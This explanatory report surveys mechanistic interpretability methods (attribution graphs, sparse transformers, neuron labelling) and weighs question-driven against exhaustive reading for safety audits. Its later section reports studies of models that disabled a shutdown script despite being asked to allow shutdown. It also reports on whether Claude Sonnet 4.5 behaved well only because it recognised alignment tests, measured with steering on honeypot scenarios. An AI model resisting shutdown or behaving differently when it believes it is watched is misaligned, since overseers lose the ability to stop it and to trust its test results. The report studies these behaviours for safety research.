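# Question-driven versus exhaustive reading of neural network circuits for AI safety

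## What a circuit explanation is and why people struggle to read one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers design the training process, but the network learns its own internal procedures, and in most cases nobody knows what they are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it.

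A circuit explanation describes which internal parts of a language model led to a given output, and through which steps. Safety researchers hope to use these explanations to check things that a model's text may not reveal, such as whether the model pursues a hidden goal or what makes it refuse a harmful request. But each explanation takes a long time to read and covers very little of a model, so it matters a lot how much of the model someone has to read before drawing a conclusion about its safety.

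### Layers, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and outputs one new token at a time. In between, the text passes through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers carry information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

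For years most researchers thought the obvious plan, reading a model neuron by neuron, was hopeless because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

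Researchers turned to features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that stands for a recognisable concept or role, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city". A second network learns the features from the model's activity. A person, or nowadays another language model, then names each feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active. The name is an interpretation, so it can be wrong.

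A circuit is a set of features or other model parts, and the causal links between them, that together produce a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit with interventions, which are experiments in which they suppress, strengthen or swap an internal component and measure what changes. Interventions are much easier in a language model than in a brain, because a researcher can overwrite any intermediate value in the model's computation and let the rest run.

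### How researchers make an attribution graph

Anthropic published an influential method for finding circuits in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, which is a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

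The work starts with a replacement model, a more interpretable approximation of the original. Ameisen and colleagues trained a network of features to replace the MLP layers. Each feature takes input from the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training penalizes both the squared gap between the features' combined output and the true MLP output, and how much the features are active. Without the activity penalty, the result would not be readable. The largest replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

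The replacement model only roughly approximates the original. Ameisen and colleagues also built replacements for a small 18-layer research model, and the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. So before drawing a graph, researchers correct the replacement for the prompt they are studying. They add error nodes, which hold the part of the original model's activity that the replacement misses and which nobody can interpret. They also record which tokens each attention layer drew information from when the original model processed the prompt, and hold those attention patterns fixed.

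After these corrections, the outputs agree exactly on that prompt. They would agree even if the approximation were bad, because the error nodes supply whatever it misses. The agreement therefore does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

When the attention patterns are fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the source feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. A researcher can then work out how much of the input to a "say Austin" feature came from "Texas" features. But with the patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens without showing why it moved.

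Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of links, so an algorithm prunes it, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The amount of pruning is adjustable. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. Pruning less raised the score to 0.87 but left 236 nodes. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

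The rest of the 2025 method was manual. A reader opened one feature after another, studied the text examples, wrote a label, and merged features that played the same role on the prompt into a group, or "supernode". In an example about the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because the acronym depended only on the word starting with D. The differences might have mattered on another prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

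This last step produces the boxes-and-arrows diagram in a published paper. The diagram is one person's summary of a pruned graph, and the graph describes an approximation of the model.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably answer in two steps, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have seen Dallas and Austin together so often in training that it skips the state.

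The attribution graph contained both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promoted "say Austin" features and the output itself. The second route linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The graph also had a late feature that made "Austin" less likely, and Lindsey and colleagues could only guess that such features regulate the model's confidence.

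All of that was still a hypothesis about the replacement model. The researchers settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, then tested the hypothesis in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital" features, "say a capital" fell and "Texas" did not change. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

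In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California ones. They first ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer, since the prompt had not changed and Dallas has no connection with Sacramento. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

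The swap shows that the state features can control the answer. It does not show how much the path through Texas and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer, "Austin", and it was tested on only one sentence.

### Where the graphs fail

The Dallas example is a case that went well. Lindsey and colleagues reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this was a rough impression rather than a measured success rate. They wrote that even in the successful cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and they called their published cases a biased sample.

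Some of the failures result directly from how the graphs are built. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly links the earlier "Sally" to the output, but the reader learns almost nothing from this because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The same problem arose when Haiku picked the right year for the end of the Second World War from a list. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

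Error nodes can also hide the whole mechanism behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software with the letters scrambled. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where a response depends on a feature being inactive. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, and a reader who wants to know why the model made up an answer needs to know why those features were off.

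Feature labels cause other difficulties. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no single "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, so a reader who meets one has found only a fragment of the concept. Labels can also be wrong. In arithmetic, the researchers could check a feature against every sum of two numbers below 100, and they discovered that they had mislabelled several. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. Hardly any other subject allows such a complete check, and the researchers expected labels for something like the many kinds of refusal to be worse.

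Readers also have to sort through many features that don't explain how the model found its answer. On an addition prompt, many active features indicate only that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but the reader has to recognise them before setting them aside. With this sorting and the judgement calls about grouping, a single prompt can take a trained reader an hour or more.

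A circuit explanation may also be unfaithful to the original model, and reading it more carefully cannot fix that. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over more layers, the effects diverged considerably. A long chain of arrows is therefore less trustworthy than a short one, unless someone has tested it in the original model.

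### What researchers have added since

The gap around attention has narrowed the most. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an attention layer scores each pair of positions by combining the activity at one with the activity at the other. If both activities are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, and a researcher can list the largest terms. In the Aunt Sally example, the layer matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at the right place, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice example, the layer attended to "correct answer" features.

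The extension still does not automatically show why the model ignored the other positions, which is often half of the explanation. It also gives the reader more to interpret, because pairs of features now need explaining as well as single ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem differently, by splitting the space in which attention scores arise into a small number of readable components.

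Other work automates the grouping. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) cluster the parts of a graph by what influences them and what they influence, then have a language model describe each cluster. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They give a language model written descriptions of the features and ask it to form the groups, which costs about five cents for a small graph. They tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, answered by Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. The middle step was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half, and the method found it in 97 of them. Suppressing the group for that step lowered the probability of the right answer and amplifying it raised that probability, which suggests that the Dallas path is not specific to one sentence or one model.

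In those 100 cases, though, the researchers already knew what the middle step should be. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure. When Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences and had a language model pick the ten most promising, they judged two of the ten interesting. With automation, drafting a diagram takes very little work, but researchers have not yet shown that the draft can be trusted when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

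A more radical proposal, from late 2026, is to go back to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found neurons making two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

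If these results hold up, researchers could drop the learned replacement for the MLP layers and its error nodes. They would still have an enormous number of parts to understand, and knowing what each neuron does is not enough to know what the neurons do together.

Some newer tools bypass circuits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a verbaliser, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary language, so the reader gets sentences instead of a diagram.

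### Two ways of reading, and the dispute between them

Exhaustive reading is the attempt to understand every component of a model, or of a defined part of it, and how the components combine. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the goal as reading a network the way people read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. A collection of attribution graphs, however large, would not provide such a description, because each graph is valid for only one prompt.

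Question-driven reading means examining only the parts of a model's internals needed to answer a question stated in advance. The Texas swap is a small example. It tests whether the state features can steer the model's answer, and it leaves almost everything else in Haiku unread.

The choice between question-driven and exhaustive reading is about how much to read and when to stop, so it is separate from the choice of tools. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish "reverse engineering", in which researchers take a network apart and work out what each part does, from approaches in which they start with a concept and look for the matching part. A researcher with a narrow question can use either approach.

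The dispute is over whether a safety conclusion requires question-driven or exhaustive reading. Two prominent teams have moved towards question-driven reading. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a pivot from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains and defends that change. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully and now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

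These decisions are weak evidence about what safety requires. A team may give up on complete understanding because it is slow or because current incidents are pressing, but it might still be necessary. Supporters of exhaustive reading worry that the dangerous mechanism could be in the part nobody read. The case for question-driven reading is that many safety questions are narrow, and most of what a model computes is irrelevant to them.

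How far each side is right depends on the kind of claim. One verified example is enough to establish a presence claim, which is that a given mechanism exists in the model. An absence claim, that no mechanism of a given kind exists, covers the whole model, including the parts nobody has read.

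## Exhaustive reading: how a complete account would be built and tested

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, sets out the original safety argument for exhaustive reading. If researchers could identify every feature in a model, they could check whether any of them was dangerous. If none were, they could say that the model won't do certain harmful things (an absence claim). The search might also turn up dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Interpretability researchers call this idea enumerative safety.

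The paper treats superposition as a central obstacle, since nobody can list a model's features while they are still mixed together. Even a complete and correctly labelled list might not be enough, because a complete account also has to explain how features combine. For example, a model could write a convincing scam by combining features for banking, urgency and politeness, without having any feature that stands for fraud.

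To build a complete account of a model, researchers split it into units, explain every unit, map the links between them, and test whether the result accounts for what the model does.

### The four steps on a single behaviour

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) went through all four steps for one behaviour of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

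The researchers used attention heads as their units. These are the separate components of an attention layer, and each carries its own information between token positions. The researchers worked backwards from the output, at each stage replacing the signal that a head sent along a particular path with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that path mattered. Three heads near the end copied a name into the output. Four earlier heads stopped those three from attending to the repeated name, and other heads detected the repetition. The circuit had 26 heads of seven kinds.

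Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, whether it contained every part the model used, and whether it contained any unnecessary parts. It did much better than a naive circuit but failed the most demanding tests.

The model also had backup heads, which don't normally copy the name but start doing so when a researcher disables the heads that do. So if removing a part changes nothing, a researcher can't conclude that the part was idle, because another part may have taken over its function. As far as the team knew, the work was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end, but the circuit left out the MLP layers, which the behaviour depended on. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed any one MLP layer after the first, but not when they removed all of those later layers together.

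The choice of units also affects what an account can leave out. With learned features, some of the model's activity ends up in error nodes, which a list of features leaves out. Heads, neurons and individual weights are parts of the model itself, so a list of them can in principle cover everything, though each item may be harder to explain.

An exhaustive account needs links between parts of the model that hold on every prompt. Ideally, a researcher would read these links directly from the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how strongly one part affects another. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that in Anthropic's circuit tracing, these general links are so noisy that researchers have to compute links separately for each prompt to get a clean circuit.

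### How to test whether an account is complete

The simplest test is ablation, which removes a part by fixing its activity at zero or at its average. Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the model still does the task. Then they ablate only the circuit and check whether performance drops sharply.

The choice of average used for ablation matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the test sentences, so the ablated parts still carried information about the sentence's structure. Gao and colleagues averaged over the model's whole training data, which removes more information and makes the test stricter.

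Another test checks the explanations of individual units. A good explanation should predict when a unit is active and how strongly. Researchers replace the unit's real values with the predicted ones while the model runs, then measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. A label like "legal language" may sound right and still fail because it doesn't specify how active the unit will be on a particular word.

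Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, is more demanding. Gao and colleagues describe its two conditions:

- If the explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other must not change performance. Suppose the claim is that a neuron exceeds some threshold exactly when the current word is a variable containing text. Then any normal value above the threshold should work as well as any other.
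- If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, the model must tolerate any value that the unit takes anywhere in the training data. Fixing the unit at its average is a weaker version of this.

Leo Gao, first author on the sparse-transformer paper, wrote in a December 2025 essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. Researchers therefore use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones.

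A further problem for safety work is that these tests usually measure average performance on ordinary text or on one chosen task. A mechanism that acts once in ten million words contributes almost nothing to an average, so an account could leave it out and still get an excellent score.

### Models trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make exhaustive reading easier by changing the model. They trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

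The team then wrote 20 simple coding tasks, each a choice between two completions. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else ablated. Each node in these circuits is among the model's smallest parts, such as one neuron or one of the channels through which layers pass information. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits for the same tasks in an ordinary dense model that predicted code about equally well.

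One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 links. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

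The circuit for closing brackets gives better evidence of real understanding, because the researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, while a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it add too many. The model made both mistakes. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so at least one finding from the readable model applied to ordinary ones.

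This is a large improvement on the 2022 circuit. The 26 heads in that circuit have 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 in total, not counting the MLPs. By the count in Gao's essay, the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, though, because they studied an existing model, while the OpenAI team built its models to be easy to interpret. The OpenAI team also interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each.

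These explanations still cover only chosen tasks, and most of the model remains unread. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 links to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 such links. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could trace the quotation-mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubted this for the bracket circuit. The circuits also do not fully pass causal scrubbing. They meet its first condition on only some tasks, and in early experiments the second condition was much harder to meet than the test with averages.

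Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to an exhaustive approach by dropping the tasks. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tried to explain each one's effect across general text. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "near a verb of speaking". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and checked how much of the lost performance came back. They also tested keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should bring back very little. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of all positions, because such rules would be too broad to explain anything.

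About 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI team's sparse model had a rule that held up reliably on fresh text. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6%. It was 1.5% in a dense version of that model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. Among the weights that mattered most in the sparse models, about a quarter had such a rule.

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in a model designed to be readable, this method leaves roughly 85% of the nonzero weights without a reliable short explanation. Some of those weights may do very little, and others may need a longer description than the method allows. Even the reliable explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

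Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current chips work best on dense blocks of numbers. They had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. In a preliminary test, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation-mark type and carried the change across the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark.

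Even this would take too many resources to cover everything a leading model does, so they suggest bridging only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. That would be question-driven reading with a tool built for exhaustive reading.

### The 432-parameter problem

Leading language models have many billions of parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, released a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest model the centre more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next larger model it had seriously worked on had 432, and it had failed to understand that one as fully.

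Whether an account is complete depends on what counts as understanding, and Hilton's standard is unusually strict. An explanation has to produce an estimate of how well the model performs from the model's structure, without running it on examples. The practical test is whether this estimate is at least as accurate as one obtained by running the model on random inputs with the same amount of computing. The stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up everything that still looks like a coincidence, both in the explanation and in the model's accuracy once the explanation is known. Understanding is complete when this total, measured in bits, is no larger than the amount of optimization that went into selecting the model.

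The models that the centre has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. One of them has 10 parameters and handles two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. The model is simple enough that its output consists of a few linear pieces, which the researchers checked one by one. They then worked out how far the model's boundary between the two answers was from the correct one, which gave them the error rate in a handful of calculations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

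Checking piece by piece stops working in larger models because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, which handles three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. The 432-parameter model handles ten numbers and gets 95.3% of cases right. The researchers looked for features in this model, as they would in a language model, and found some, including a neuron that tracks roughly the largest number so far with one position left out. Using the same idea, they hand-built a somewhat larger network that was right 99% of the time.

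They knew what several neurons did and how to do the task well, but they could not derive this network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. Hilton would regard even matching random sampling on this model as a major research breakthrough.

The example shows that a reader can have sensible, correct labels for many parts of a network and still not know how reliably the network works as a whole. A safety reviewer could reasonably object that few audits need an exact accuracy figure. But language models can do this task easily, so a full account of one would presumably have to include something at least this difficult.

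The centre has since made progress on a different part of the problem. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. It works on untrained networks with random weights. Hilton compares this to the base case of a proof by induction and expects trained networks to be much harder.

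The safety motive is the possibility of rare disasters. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine an automatic detector that marks each output as catastrophic or not. If a catastrophic output occurs once in a billion inputs, sampling will almost certainly miss it, but a calculation from the weights might catch it. The centre wants an algorithm to do this calculation, so an exhaustive account of this kind might be useful to a computer but unreadable to a person. Hilton doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for the approach.

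### Why some researchers still want full understanding

Gao's essay appeared just as Google DeepMind's team was moving to question-driven work, and it defends the older goal with two main arguments.

Gao compares studying a model's mechanisms to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a value at a chosen point while the program runs. Each one gives a little information, but together they can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect anything in it, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help similarly when behaviour alone can't distinguish between two hypotheses, such as that the model is scheming or that it isn't.

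This is a good argument for being able to inspect any part of a model, but a weaker one for reading every part, because a programmer with a debugger still looks only at the few places relevant to the bug. One commenter on the essay replied that full human understanding is probably unattainable, and that anything less starts to resemble the pragmatic approach.

Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Knowledge of mechanisms should stay useful for longer, and might at least give some warning before a method fails. The bracket-counting result supports this slightly, since the weakness researchers found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. But those dense models were similar in ability to the sparse model, and a future system could differ from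 today's models far more.

The essay allows that full understanding may be impossible and doesn't claim that it is close. Its proposed next goal is an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, in the hope that patterns found in that model would make the next one easier to read.

### Labelled neurons in an ordinary model

If ordinary neurons are as readable as some researchers now think, special training may not be needed. In October 2026, Cammarata gave very optimistic figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". By this estimate, roughly 90% of poles do one main job, many with closely related minor uses, and about 7% do two related jobs. The other 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons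 interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns against relying on a single number. The shares depend on how much weak activity a reader includes and on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or three. Sometimes an apparent second job comes from a flaw in the tool. Inspection showed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". These uses had seemed unrelated because the tool covered only the preceding words.

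The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, tests such descriptions on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

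In the harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then simulated it by putting back activity predicted from its description. Where the neuron is strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. That is impressive for a short piece of text, but the result is for single neurons. Testing a complete account would mean simulating all the neurons together, with errors from early layers feeding into later ones. The descriptions also become less precise as the activity gets weaker. Weak activity matters little on average, but it could still matter a great deal in rare cases.

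Labelling every neuron would not be enough to understand a model. The labels cover only the MLP layers, not attention. They also describe parts one at a time, and the 432-parameter network shows that this can fall far short of explaining what the parts do together. The unexplained 2 to 4% is also a problem for enumerative safety, because in a model of this size it probably amounts to thousands of neurons, and nobody can rule out that a dangerous mechanism uses some of them.

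### The poor track record, and how much one output involves

Some critics think researchers should stop expecting this to work. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that more than a decade of research has had almost no practical return. They list methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomized layers of the model. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have one clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and the explanation got worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

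The list is fair, but it dates from May 2025, before the sparse circuits and the recent neuron results, which are better than anything on it. None of these newer results is a complete account of a model that people use, so the record is still a good reason not to count on having such an account soon. It is weaker evidence against narrower work, which can succeed without explaining the whole model.

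Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a leading model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the exceptions, which is often where safety failures occur. Supporters of exhaustive reading can answer that the account doesn't have to be short. No single person knows every line of a large operating system, yet people still find and fix faults in it. But supporters then have to give up the idea of one reader who understands the model, and they still haven't established how large the account would be.

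*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size by measuring how much of a model is used to predict one token. The researchers studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and treated every transfer of information within a model as a link, including each attention head's transfer from one token to another. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a 100-token input gives about 5 million links. Starting from the output, the researchers added links one at a time, choosing those that carried the largest share of the signal. They then ran the model with only these links and compared its predictions with the original ones.

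About 0.1% of the links were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. In the 100-token example, that is still about 5,000 links for one token. With 1% of the links, or about 50,000, the reduced model recovered 40 to 60% of the probability that the full model spreads over possible next tokens. Recovering much more took around ten times as many links. The models also used more links when they were uncertain and when the likely next word was rare.

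These numbers may be too high. The method selects links by signal size without testing whether each one matters, so a better method might find smaller sets. Repetition between inputs would also save a reader some work. For two random inputs, about half of the components that appear in at least one of their 0.1% sets appear in both. However, around half of the links in these small sets belong to attention, which neuron labels don't cover.

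The behavior that matters for safety may take the most links to explain. A model usually picks its next token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so a harmful continuation with a one-in-a-thousand chance will sometimes occur. A few thousand links may explain the most likely answer, but explaining why the model gives the harmful one any chance could take far more.

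## Question-driven reading: from a stated question to a tested answer

A safety reviewer often wants to know why a model did one alarming thing, and rarely needs to explain everything it might write next. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know why models had resisted shutdown. Nanda, Smith and colleagues describe the case in the post that announced the team's change of direction. The team found its answer without looking inside the model.

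### A model that would not shut down

In the experiment, a model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and ran a command to fetch each new one. It received a message that fetching the next problem would shut it down before it had finished the set. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was also in the terminal, and sometimes did, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

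The model may have resisted because it was trying to keep itself running, or because it had two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. Telling the model which instruction matters more should end the resistance if it was confused, but might not if it was protecting itself.

The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found fairly clear signs of confusion. They then added to the prompt that shutdown takes absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and the team investigated no further.

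This result rules out a drive to keep running that is strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker one. It also applies only to Gemini. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialize in coding, occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

### The steps in general

More technical investigations also start from a question whose possible answers predict different results. "Is this model safe?" is too vague, because almost any observation fits either answer.

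The researcher then needs a contrast, which is a pair of prompts, responses or models that differ in the thing of interest and in as little else as possible. Subtracting the internal activity in one case from the activity in the other removes most of what they share. In the shutdown case, the contrast was a prompt with and without one instruction.

Next, the researcher tries the simplest and quickest methods. Nanda and colleagues suggest changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, and prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". They also suggest steering and probes, two simple methods that use the model's internals. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activity while it runs, and a probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from that activity. Researchers start with these methods because they learn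 more per hour from quick ones, and because each added layer of complexity brings more settings to choose and more places for bugs. The team used to believe that working with internals was inherently more rigorous, but no longer does.

If low-effort methods don't answer the question, the researcher looks for the components responsible, perhaps using learned features or an attribution graph, and intervenes on them. The intervention needs a control, such as an equally strong change to something unrelated, and the researcher should measure its effect on the model's behaviour. By the DeepMind team's standard, a feature whose label suggests that the model has noticed a test is weak evidence. Finding that steering with a direction made from test-related prompts changes how often the model commits blackmail is better evidence.

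It makes sense to stop an investigation when all the remaining explanations would lead to the same decision. Some investigations never reach that point, so the DeepMind team also sets a time limit. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and it advises against extending work more than once if it has produced nothing testable.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognized the tests?

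When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model also often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. If it behaved well because it recognized the test, suppressing that recognition should bring back some misaligned behaviour, but it should change nothing if the model was simply better behaved.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the experiment. The researchers first compared the final model with an earlier training snapshot and listed the features whose activity had grown most. On the misalignment tests, several of the top ten features were for fake or fictional content. For one set of tests, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the growth there could not come from the model's own remarks about being in a test. They picked four features from this comparison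 and found six more by less systematic means.

They also made four directions much more simply. For one, they gave the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence about a real scenario, then subtracted the activity at the end of the second from the activity at the end of the first.

The researchers then pushed the model's activity away from each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, and reran the tests. The main test set had 100 "honeypots", which are invented situations that tempt the model to do something wrong.

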